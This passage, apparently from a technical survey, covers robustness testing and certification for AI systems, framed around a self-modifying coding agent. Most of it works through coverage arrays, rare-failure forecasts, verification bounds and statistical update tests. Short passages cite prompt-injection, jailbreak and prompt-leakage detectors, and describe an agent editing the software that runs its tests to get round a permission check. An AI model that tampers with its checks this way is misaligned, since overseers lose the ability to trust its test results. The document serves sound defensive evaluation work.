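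Combinatorial test design reduces the number of runs by covering many pairs of values in each test. A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of values for any $t$ factors appears at least once. *FairSense* (2025) notes that 12 tests can cover every pair for ten settings with two values each, compared with 1,024 tests for every full combination. For the coding agent, each entry point can be a factor with 25 values, one for each combination of size and duration. A test that disturbs all six entry points covers 15 of the 9,375 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 625 tests, and an array of exactly that size exists. Covering every combination of values at three entry points would take at least 15,625 tests.

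*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, explains why testers stop at small combinations of factors. Most failures in NIST's studies of conventional software involved only one or two factors, and NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six. It calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but says they cannot guarantee finding every defect.

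This rule may not hold for AI agents. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests deep learning systems, describes the rule as an assumption of the method. Conventional software also usually gives the same result each time, but an agent's results can vary between runs. If a harmful pair of perturbations makes the agent fail in only 10 percent of runs, a single test would miss that pair nine times out of ten. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, testers would need to repeat the array 29 times, for a total of 18,125 runs.

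Disturbing six places at once can also hide failures. If a false tool description makes the agent stop immediately, a false note in its memory never takes effect. Testers should therefore also run the 150 single perturbations separately. Order matters too in a self-modifying system, because a false note followed by an evaluator fault may leave the agent with a different skill than the same two disturbances in reverse. The array of 625 tests does not cover differences in order.

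### Transfer between families of perturbations

Early studies of image classifiers gave little reason to expect that robustness to one family of perturbations implies robustness to others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that defences provided little robustness against attacks their developers had not trained for. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reported that training against one family, such as elastic deformation of the image, could make a classifier more vulnerable to others. Testing at a single perturbation size could hide this, so the paper recommends a wide range of sizes. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) found that penalising how much a model's response varies within the known family of attacks was a partial remedy.

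Recent results on language-model agents also show limited transfer. Xu and colleagues used 12 families of perturbations. Each family changed either the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work or the tool descriptions, by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making information wrong. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional work in finance, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (long tasks with software tools).

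Every model did worse under perturbation, by an average of 21.8 percent of its score on APEX-Agents and 26.4 percent on Toolathlon. Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on APEX-Agents, losing 2.5 percent, but it lost 28.1 percent on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6 percent on APEX-Agents and 23.6 percent on Toolathlon. Incorrect procedures lowered scores slightly more than any other family of perturbations on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request lowered them by far the most on Toolathlon. With only 25 tasks per benchmark, some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise.

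Perturbation families that disturbed the same part of the input harmed performance on more similar sets of tasks than families that shared only the type of error. A tester who can run only a few tests should therefore cover different parts of the input before trying several types of error on the same part. Even so, each family affected a distinct set of tasks.

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found agents much more sensitive to faulty tool results than to unclear or contradictory users. The Toolathlon result differs, but Xu and colleagues altered the tool descriptions, so the two studies did not test the same "tool noise". Test reports should name the exact change, not only its broad category.

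Training on disturbances helps against the kinds used in training. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with unclear users and faulty tools. Qwen3-32B averaged 46.0 on noisy airline tasks after this training, compared with 39.0 after the same training without noise. The agents also improved on undisturbed tasks. But the test noise came from the same two sources as the training noise, so the result is little evidence about other families of disturbance.

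### Holding out whole families

A tester can measure transfer by withholding a whole family of perturbations while developers train or repair the system, then testing on that family alone. Repeating this for each family gives a separate estimate of how the system handles each one when it is new. Dividing the tests at random does not work, because variants of the same perturbation end up in both the withheld tests and the ones developers use.

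*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that a classifier recognised malicious prompts with 100 percent accuracy when the data were divided at random, but with 75.5 percent accuracy when three types of attack were withheld from training. In the random division, 70 percent of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, withheld each of 18 datasets in turn and found that the usual method of evaluation had overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. AUC measures how often a classifier ranks a malicious prompt above a harmless one.

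Two other papers found hardly any loss. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld each of four attack families in turn, and its detector still caught an average of 99.98 percent of the attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trained a defence only on plainly worded harmful requests. The defence rejected 96.4 percent of attacks, compared with 96.6 percent when its training also included two families of jailbreaks.

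This is probably because these families had a lot in common. All four leakage attacks try to extract a system prompt, and a jailbreak is usually a harmful request with something wrapped around it. A false memory and a faulty evaluator have much less in common, so these results are weak evidence for transfer between a self-modifying system's entry points. Both papers also used existing attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a defence may do much better.

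For the coding agent, a tester could withhold evaluator faults while the developers strengthen the agent against the other five entry points. The tester has to restore a saved copy of the agent after the test so that it doesn't keep what it learned. Once the developers use the results to make repairs, evaluator faults no longer count as unseen.

The zero-failure formula also applies to whole families. If the agent withstands all six withheld families, the upper limit on the share of families that would defeat it is 39 percent. To lower that limit to 5 percent, the agent would have to withstand 59 families without a failure. These limits hold only if the tester drew the families at random from everything the agent might meet. In practice, testers choose families they already know about, so the true share could be higher than the limit.

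### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

By Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 tests without a failure cannot halve the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 200,000. For failures this rare, testers need to learn more from a passing run than that it passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability $p$ that the model gives a harmful response to each query, instead of recording only a pass or fail. This probability might be one in a million for a query that the model refuses every time anyone tries it. They then forecast the highest $p$ among a much larger number of queries.

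The forecast uses the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, suggests that at high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The line then forecasts a probability of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

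The researchers checked their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst case. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if this average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

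These tests drew both sets of queries from the same distribution and did not include attackers who adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One cause of such errors is that the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of input, so the line describes only the common kinds.

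Training models to make their worst cases more predictable reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. This implies that a forecast made for one version of a self-modifying system may be wrong for the next, since ordinary updates can also change how the highest scores are distributed.

Another approach is to make the failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activations to create a less safe version, samples responses from it, and weights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The same number of ordinary samples would have a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful response. The estimate applies to only one query, so the tester still has to find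 the dangerous queries.

### How self-modification ages a test set

A test set can lose coverage without anyone changing it. Suppose the coding agent's updater mostly proposes edits to the instruction file, and the tests cover 95 percent of its proposals. A revised updater then starts writing shell scripts, and coverage falls to 60 percent. The old tests still pass, and the failure rate among the covered proposals is still at most 1 percent. But because there is no evidence about the scripts, the upper bound on the overall failure rate has risen from about 6 to 41 percent.

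Gong and colleagues describe other ways in which tests lose coverage. An agent may learn to modify the software that runs its tests instead of bypassing a permission directly, and a test that checks only for bypasses would miss this. A system that chooses its own tasks may favour those it already does well, leaving its weaknesses untested. Attackers and defenders that train together may specialise in each other and neglect other kinds of attack. Testers also weaken the evidence if they keep using the same tests to select updates.

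New tests restore some coverage, but they make it harder to tell whether the system has become worse. Suppose version 12 of the coding agent bypasses permissions in 6 percent of runs on a new test. The latest update may have caused this, or the weakness may have been there since version 1. The tester can check by running the new test on saved versions. A version with a 6 percent failure rate has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 50 runs in a row, so 50 runs per version are usually enough to detect the weakness. If the weakness persisted once it appeared, the tester can find the first affected version by repeatedly halving the range, which means testing at most four versions. This requires saved copies of the evaluator and the test environment as well as the agent.

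If version 1 has the same 6 percent rate, the new test has improved coverage and the agent has not gotten worse in this respect. Gong and colleagues recommend reporting the number of newly discovered failures separately from changes in risk over time. Testers should keep running the old tests so that scores from different versions are comparable. They can also record how many of the updater's proposals fall outside every tested category, and the developer can hold those proposals back until tests for them exist.

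## Bounding the robustness of one fixed version

A certificate covers every perturbation in a stated set, not just the ones tested, because it comes from a calculation about the whole set. The calculation applies to one frozen version of the system, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an updated version unless the developer shows that it still holds.

### Carrying a range through a network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to obtain such a guarantee. The verifier starts with a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain the value of each neuron. Consider a network with one input $x$, two neurons and one output $y$:

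$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x+1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose a disturbance can move $x$ anywhere from $-2$ to $2$. Then $h_1$ lies between 0 and 3, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so the output lies between $0-1=-1$ and $3-0=3$. This proves that no disturbance in the range can push the output above 3.

The true range is only 0 to 2. The limit of 3 combines $h_1 = 3$, which requires $x = 2$, with $h_2 = 0$, which requires $x$ to be at most 1. Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by bounding each neuron with a straight line in $x$, which keeps track of the fact that both neurons read the same input. Over this range $h_1 \le 0.75(x+2)$ and $h_2 \ge 0.75(x-1)$, so

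$$y \le 0.75(x+2) - 0.75(x-1) = 2.25.$$

A similar pair of lines gives a lower limit of $-0.25$. The line under $h_2$ can have any slope from 0 to 1, and a slope of either 0 or 1 would again give an upper limit of 3. The widely used α-CROWN method chooses the slopes by gradient descent (*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, 2024).

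Verifiers close the remaining gap with branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases. If the verifier cuts the range at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, each neuron is either on or off throughout each piece, the lines fit exactly, and the limits become 0 and 2. In a large network every further split can double the number of cases, so an exact answer may take exponentially long.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses an example in which each step replaces a pair of numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, with $0.6(h_1+h_2)$ and $0.6(h_2-h_1)$. This rotates the pair by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by about 15 percent. Suppose both numbers start between $-1$ and $1$, and each step counts as a layer.

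| Layers | True limit on each number | Interval limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 38 |
| 50 | 0.00027 | 9,100 |

After one layer the possible pairs form a tilted square. The verifier draws an upright box around it, and the box's corners contain pairs that cannot occur. The next layer tilts the whole box, and the verifier must draw a larger one around it. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. Linear bounds would be exact here because the layers are linear. In an ordinary network each nonlinear layer adds some error, and *BaB-ND* (2024) notes that the number of approximations in the original CROWN method grows with the square of the number of such layers.

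*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in this annual competition again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The largest network in the benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks disturb only a single pixel. The transformers in the image-robustness benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers made them this small because transformers are hard to verify. The permitted disturbance in that benchmark is 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The models that run coding agents have billions of parameters, so nobody can apply these tools to them directly.

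### Lipschitz and contraction bounds over many rounds

For a loop, it is often easier to bound the factor by which one round can multiply a difference. The largest such factor is the Lipschitz constant $L$. After $t$ rounds, the gap between two copies of the system is at most $L^t$ times its starting size. With $L=1.1$, fifty rounds allow a factor of about 117, so a difference of 0.01 could grow to 1.17, though the real difference may well shrink. With $L=0.9$, at most about 0.5 percent of any difference remains after fifty rounds.

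If $L$ is below 1, a lasting disturbance of at most $d$ per round has a total effect of at most $d/(1-L)$, as in the one-number recursion. With $L=1.1$, the bound is about $1{,}164d$ after fifty rounds and keeps growing. A developer who can prove that $L$ is below 1 therefore has a guarantee that holds for any number of rounds.

The way to bound $L$ for a network that takes the least computation is to multiply the constants of its layers. Each of the two layers in the small network above can stretch a difference by a factor of up to $\sqrt2$, so $L \le 2$. The true constant is 1, because the output never changes faster than $x$. From the undisturbed output of 1 at $x=0$, the bound allows anything from $-3$ to $5$, a wider range than intervals gave. Multiplying the constants assumes that the direction one layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most,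 which rarely happens.

The result also depends on how the verifier measures distance. Xie and Alanwar's rotating loop has a constant of 0.85 if distance means ordinary length, and 1.2 if it means the larger of the two coordinates. Both values are correct, but only the first proves that the loop is stable. When an input disturbance of up to $\varepsilon$ enters every round, the state stays within about $4.7\varepsilon$ of zero. An interval calculation, which tracks boxes, gives a limit of about $22{,}700\varepsilon$ after fifty rounds, while one that tracks discs gives $4.7\varepsilon$.

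Xie and Alanwar apply this reasoning to sequence models such as Mamba, which read a text of any length into a memory of fixed size. In the simplest memory cell, each token changes the stored value $h$ to $ah+u$, and a perturbed token can alter both $a$ and $u$. If $a$ lies within $a_r$ of $a_c$ and $u$ within $u_r$ of $u_c$, the bounds on $h$ settle around a centre $c^*$ with radius $r^*$:

$$c^* = \frac{u_c}{1-a_c}, \qquad r^* = \frac{a_r|c^*|+u_r}{1-(a_c+a_r)}.$$

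For $a$ between 0.88 and 0.92 and $u$ between 0.9 and 1.1, this gives a range from 6.25 to 13.75. The true long-run range is 7.5 to 13.75, so the upper limit is exact and the lower one is somewhat loose. The calculation takes the same amount of computation for ten tokens as for ten million.

Small models of one type, trained with this bound as part of the objective, kept certificates for contexts of unlimited length and were more than 80 percent accurate on undisturbed text. Mamba models fell below 78 percent accuracy in two of three training runs. The certificates also have a less obvious drawback, because contraction erases useful information along with harmful information. In these experiments, models of the successful type retained no detectable evidence of a document 4,096 tokens after reading it. A coding agent whose whole state contracted would likewise lose useful lessons as well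 as false notes.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function gives a less restrictive proof of stability. It is a score $V$ that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else in some region, and lower after each round. In the rotating loop, $V=h_1^2+h_2^2$ works because every round multiplies it by 0.72. This proves stability from every starting point and over any number of rounds. Most nonlinear systems are stable only within some region, so the verifier has to prove that $V$ falls throughout that region and that the system cannot leave it.

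Nobody has a general formula for $V$, so researchers often train a neural network to represent it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train the controller and $V$ together. They then search for states where $V$ rises, add these counterexamples to the training data and repeat. When the search stops finding any, a verifier based on linear bounds tries to prove that none exist. A learned $V$ is rarely exactly zero at the target, so they leave a small region around the target out of the proof. The proof therefore shows that the system reaches this region and stays there, but not that it settles at one point.

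| System | State variables | What the researchers established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simple control tasks | 2 | Every start in a region leads to a small region around the target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Flat model of a quadrotor | 6 | The system cannot leave one region | 58 hours |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | No proof, but over a million sampled runs all converged | none |

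For the full quadrotor, longer searches kept finding states where $V$ rises. Such a state rules out a proof based on this $V$, but it doesn't show that the controller fails, since another $V$ might work. By the rule of three, a million runs without a failure limit the share of failing starting states to about three in a million, but only for starting states drawn the same way.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) show that checking Lyapunov functions built from a common type of network is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reduces the work by using a network that is positive away from the target by construction, which leaves fewer conditions to check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions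 through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds persistent disturbances, and still identifies the growth in computation with the number of state variables as the main obstacle.

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical estimate. The method samples many states where $V$ falls most slowly or rises, fits an extreme value distribution, and accepts the system if $V$ still falls in the estimated worst case. Within ten minutes, three exact methods based on neural networks accepted systems with at most 2, 2 and 10 variables. An algebraic method reached 20, and the statistical method reached 500. But the 500-variable system was linear, and standard matrix calculations already settle the stability of linear systems of that size. The estimate also requires samples that cover the whole region thoroughly. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generally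 confirm this, so they call the result a conditional certificate.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis addresses a narrower question: whether any permitted starting state and disturbance can lead to an unsafe state within a fixed number of rounds. The verifier computes a set containing every state possible after one round, uses that set to compute the next, and continues to the last round. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe through that round. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sets can also include states the system can't reach, and the unsafe state may be one of them.

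In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compare six tools on 12 standard discrete-time tasks with neural network controllers. The specification holds in eight of the tasks, and their own tool, CLIPPER, certified six of those. The largest tasks it certified had six state variables, and one of them, a cruise controller, took half a second to certify over 50 steps. CLIPPER also enclosed the states of a 12-variable aircraft over 20 steps, but the aircraft does not meet its specification. No tool solved the 12-variable quadrotor task.

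The wrapping effect can also slow verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a task to check whether a simple vehicle reaches its target within ten seconds. The starting position varies by only 0.05 in each direction, and the controller has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. CLIPPER took 79 seconds because it encloses the states in upright boxes and has to split them repeatedly as the vehicle turns. CORA, a tool whose sets can tilt, took 13 seconds.

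Lyapunov and reachability proofs require equations that describe one round of the system. No one can write such equations for a whole coding agent whose state includes a file of English instructions, but a developer can write them for a small part of the agent, such as the rule that decides which commands it may run.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box, so it needs no equations. It turns a noise test into a worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the model rather than to the original. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input dimension.

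Suppose $f$ gives the top answer with probability at least $p_A$ under this noise, and any other answer with probability at most $p_B$. The theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, guarantees that $g$ keeps its answer for every change to the input shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99,

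$$R = 0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16.$$

The worst possible $f$ switches its answer at a flat boundary perpendicular to the change in the input. If at least 99 percent of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is at least 2.326 standard deviations away, which is 1.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5. If an attacker moves the input by less than that, the noisy copies move with it, but more than half stay on the original side, so the majority answer stays the same.

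The tester has to estimate $p_A$ from samples, so the certificate can be wrong. If all $n$ samples give the same answer and the tester accepts a 0.1 percent chance of error, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$. The bound reaches 0.99 with 688 unanimous samples. With 100,000 it rises to 0.99993, but the radius grows only from 1.16 to 1.91. More noise would give a larger radius, but $f$ would also make more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 49 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes shorter than 0.5.

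A noise test of the unsmoothed system can't support this conclusion. With 10,000 inputs, noise of 0.5 in each has a typical total length of 50, but passing the test certifies a radius of only about 1.2, even after smoothing. The developer must also deploy $g$, not $f$. This is practical for a classifier that decides whether a proposed edit bypasses a permission, since it can run 688 times before anyone acts on its answer. Smoothing a coding agent that deletes files is impractical because the agent would have to carry out the action 688 times before taking a vote.

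### What exists for language models and agents

Text has no natural equivalent of a short distance in every direction, so certificates for language models cover lists of edits. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothing to certify models against synonym substitution. It reports that earlier methods, based on deleting words or removing noise, gave loose bounds and required computationally heavy sampling. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies that performance stays acceptable on all but a stated share, such as 10 percent, of randomly varied prompts, rather than in the worst case. Even this weaker guarantee held only to a limited extent for standard models.

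Other certificates cover changes to the training data. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and uses the answer that gets the most votes. One changed example affects only one model, so it can narrow the gap between the top two answers by at most two votes. If 50 models split 35 to 15, changing any nine examples cannot change the answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends this method from single tokens to phrases and conversations of several turns. The method requires 50 training runs in this example, and the guarantee covers a few bad examples but not a data source that has become unreliable as a whole.

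Safety guarantees weaken quickly over many turns. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) start from the probability $p$ that a conversation stays safe for one more turn under the worst permitted message. The guarantee for $k$ turns is $p^k$, so a guarantee of 0.95 per turn falls to 0.08 after 50 turns.

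The paper proposes an alternative bound, $\beta^k$, where $\beta$ is the guaranteed probability that a turn is safe and also keeps most of the distance from unsafe states. It presents this bound as an improvement when $\beta$ exceeds $p$. But every turn that meets this stricter condition is also safe, so $\beta$ cannot exceed $p$ if $p$ is the true worst case. Any gain would have to come from estimating the per-turn probability more accurately.

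The researchers estimate these quantities with 100 samples for each cluster of similar conversations. Even if all 100 were safe, the 95 percent lower confidence limit would be 0.97 per turn, or 0.55 over 20 turns. Sampling conversations also does not establish the worst case over all of them. The researchers' formal guarantee covers small character edits, up to five characters in the main experiments. They also tested attacks that gradually change the meaning of a conversation, but the guarantee does not cover those.

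For agents, the most promising work certifies the software around the model. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats the model as a controller and the software around it as the system being controlled. The researchers use logs of states, actions and outcomes to build a filter that limits the probability of an unsafe outcome within a bounded task. They tested it with a scripted agent and three language models, but the guarantee applies to any model whose actions pass through the filter, provided the logs reflect how the tools will respond later. For a coding agent that cannot edit the filter, this is much more useful than a certificate about five characters. Certificates also exist for single steps. *CAGE* (2026) describes one for how often an agent chooses the right tool when an attacker writes the tool descriptions.

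| Method | Set covered | Cost | Tightness | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range for every input | About two ordinary runs of the network | Often very loose in deep networks | Small sequence models with unlimited context |
| Linear bounds with branch and bound | A range for every input | Seconds to hours, exponential in the worst case | Exact if the search finishes | Benchmarks up to 138 million parameters, some with one disturbed pixel |
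| Lipschitz and contraction | Every change up to a stated length, over any number of rounds | Low if the layer constants are multiplied | Usually loose | Any size, but often too loose to use |
| Lyapunov function | Every start in a region, with no horizon | Seconds for 2 variables, 21 hours for 4 | Depends on the choice of $V$ | 4 variables for arrival near the target, 6 for staying in a region |
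| Reachable sets | Every start and disturbance in stated ranges, up to a horizon | Under a second to several minutes | Loose when states rotate | 6 variables certified in discrete time |
| Randomised smoothing | Every change up to a stated length, for the smoothed system | Hundreds to many thousands of runs per answer | Best possible if only the probabilities under noise are known | ImageNet classifiers, and language models for limited edits |

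The sizes for Lyapunov functions and reachable sets come from Li and colleagues and from Akinwande and colleagues.

### Is the certified set worth certifying?

Critics can reasonably object that these sets have little to do with the disturbances people worry about. For a colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a certificate with a radius of 1.16 covers changing one value from 0 to 1. It does not cover changing every value by 1/255, which nobody would notice, because that change has a length of 1.52. Standard smoothing certifies only a ball, though *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to stretched regions that permit larger changes in some inputs than in others. The mismatch is worse for text, where "do not override" and "do override" differ by four characters and a harmless paraphrase may differ by a hundred.

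The reply is that a certificate gives a floor under the margin, and an attack can only give a ceiling. If a certificate rules out failure for every perturbation smaller than $r_{\text{cert}}$, and an attack causes failure with a perturbation of size $r_{\text{attack}}$, the true margin $M$ satisfies

$$r_{\text{cert}} \;\le\; M \;\le\; r_{\text{attack}}.$$

Suppose the output of the two-neuron network must stay below 1.9, starting from $x=0$. Because the network's Lipschitz constant is 2, no change smaller than 0.45 can cause a failure. Testing changes in steps of 0.5 finds a failure at 1.0, so the margin is between 0.45 and 1.0. Intervals raise the lower bound to 0.9 and finer steps lower the upper bound to 0.9, so the margin is exactly 0.9.

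For large networks, a gap usually remains between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers that a leading verifier checked on 10,000 images each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Every pixel value could change by up to 2/255.

| Network | Accuracy without disturbance | Proved robust | Undecided | Robust accuracy lies between |
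|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% and 72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% and 74.6% |

The standard network has more images proved robust, but the wide one has fewer known failures, so looking at only one of these results would be misleading. The ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't show which network is more robust. More computing time on the undecided images would help, but further attacks on images already proved robust would be a waste.

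The floor and the ceiling must refer to the same system, property and measure of disturbance size. A certificate for a smoothed classifier and an attack on the original one do not bracket the robustness of either. Small numerical differences can cause the same mistake. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another's accepted counterexample applied only to a slightly different one. In 2026 the organisers required the disturbed input to meet the original limits exactly.

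If a valid attack succeeds inside the certified set, the certificate is wrong. The competition checks verifiers this way, and it recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. Rounding can also cause errors, since most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates do not cover a deployed network that computes with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Developers should therefore run an adversarial search inside the certified set as well as outside it.

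For the coding agent, the certified lower bound may be too low to help. Suppose a certificate covers edits of up to five characters to a web page, and an attacker succeeds by adding 25 words, or about 150 characters. The margin is then between 5 and 150 characters, and current methods are unlikely to raise the lower bound much. The developer would gain more by certifying a different property, for example that the permission filter rejects every command outside a fixed list. That proof does not depend on the page's contents, because the filter never reads them.

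## Keeping a bound valid through repeated self-modification

If the coding agent edits its permission filter, the developer needs new evidence about the filter, and new evidence usually brings a new chance of error. Suppose each update is safe with probability 0.99. If the updates are independent, a hundred of them are all safe with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. To be 95 percent sure that all hundred are safe, the developer would need each one to be safe with probability 0.9995. If the updates are not independent, the chance of at least one error is still no more than the sum of the separate chances, but at 1 percent each that sum reaches 100 percent after a hundred updates.

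### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, tried to remove the chance of error altogether. The machine starts with one program that acts on the environment and another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the possible environments, the initial software and the utility, for example the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher generates replacement programs together with proofs about them, and it runs a replacement only after proving that

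$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The right-hand side includes every replacement that the machine might find later, so the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. The proof also accounts for the new program's changes to itself, because later rewrites affect future reward. A hundred proved rewrites are therefore no riskier than one, if the axioms are true and consistent. In a relaxed version, the machine also adopts rewrites that are provably no worse.

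Some of these proofs are easy. Doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the brief installation time, and the machine can prove this without calculating the change's exact utility. But any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements because it cannot prove them worthwhile, and it ignores many more because its time and memory are limited.

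For the coding agent, the axioms are the larger obstacle. Schmidhuber's framework can handle chance, since the axioms may include probabilities, but someone would still have to describe formally how a model with billions of weights responds to an edited line of advice, and which tasks customers will send. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) also attributes the difficulty to obtaining a model and a proof for complex learning systems. Its alternative still requires evidence before every update but accepts a statistical test in place of a proof.

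### Accepting updates on a noisy score

Most self-modifying agents use a much simpler rule. They run the candidate on a small set of test problems and keep it if the score went up. If a candidate is exactly as good as the current version and their results differ on about a fifth of 40 problems, the candidate will score higher by chance about 43 percent of the time. An agent that applies this rule hundreds of times will keep many changes that do nothing or do harm.

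ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, replaces the rule with a bet. The current version and the candidate attempt the same problems, and the test ignores every problem that both get right or both get wrong. The bettor starts with wealth $E = 1$ and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on each remaining problem:

$$E \leftarrow \begin{cases} E\,(1+\lambda) & \text{if only the candidate is right,}\\ E\,(1-\lambda) & \text{if only the current version is right.}\end{cases}$$

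The agent adopts the candidate as soon as $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. If the candidate is no better, the bet is fair at best, and a bettor who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the tester checks the running total, so the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the candidate needs eight wins in a row, or ten wins if it loses once.

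The experiments used three small Qwen2.5 models with frozen weights and an editable system prompt. In each round, another language model proposed one edit, and the agent tested it on 40 reused mathematics problems. A separate set of 120 problems showed whether accuracy had really improved. In one series, no sizeable gain was available, and random sampling made the scores noisy.

| Model size (parameters) | Updates kept, usual rule | Share of these without a real gain | Change in accuracy | Updates kept, PACE |
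|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | none | 0.0 |

The usual rule therefore made 13 to 21 mostly needless changes per run. These changes did not always lower accuracy, and with only three runs per model, the loss of 3.1 points could be due to chance. The largest model rewrote its prompt 13 times and finished with the same accuracy it had at the start.

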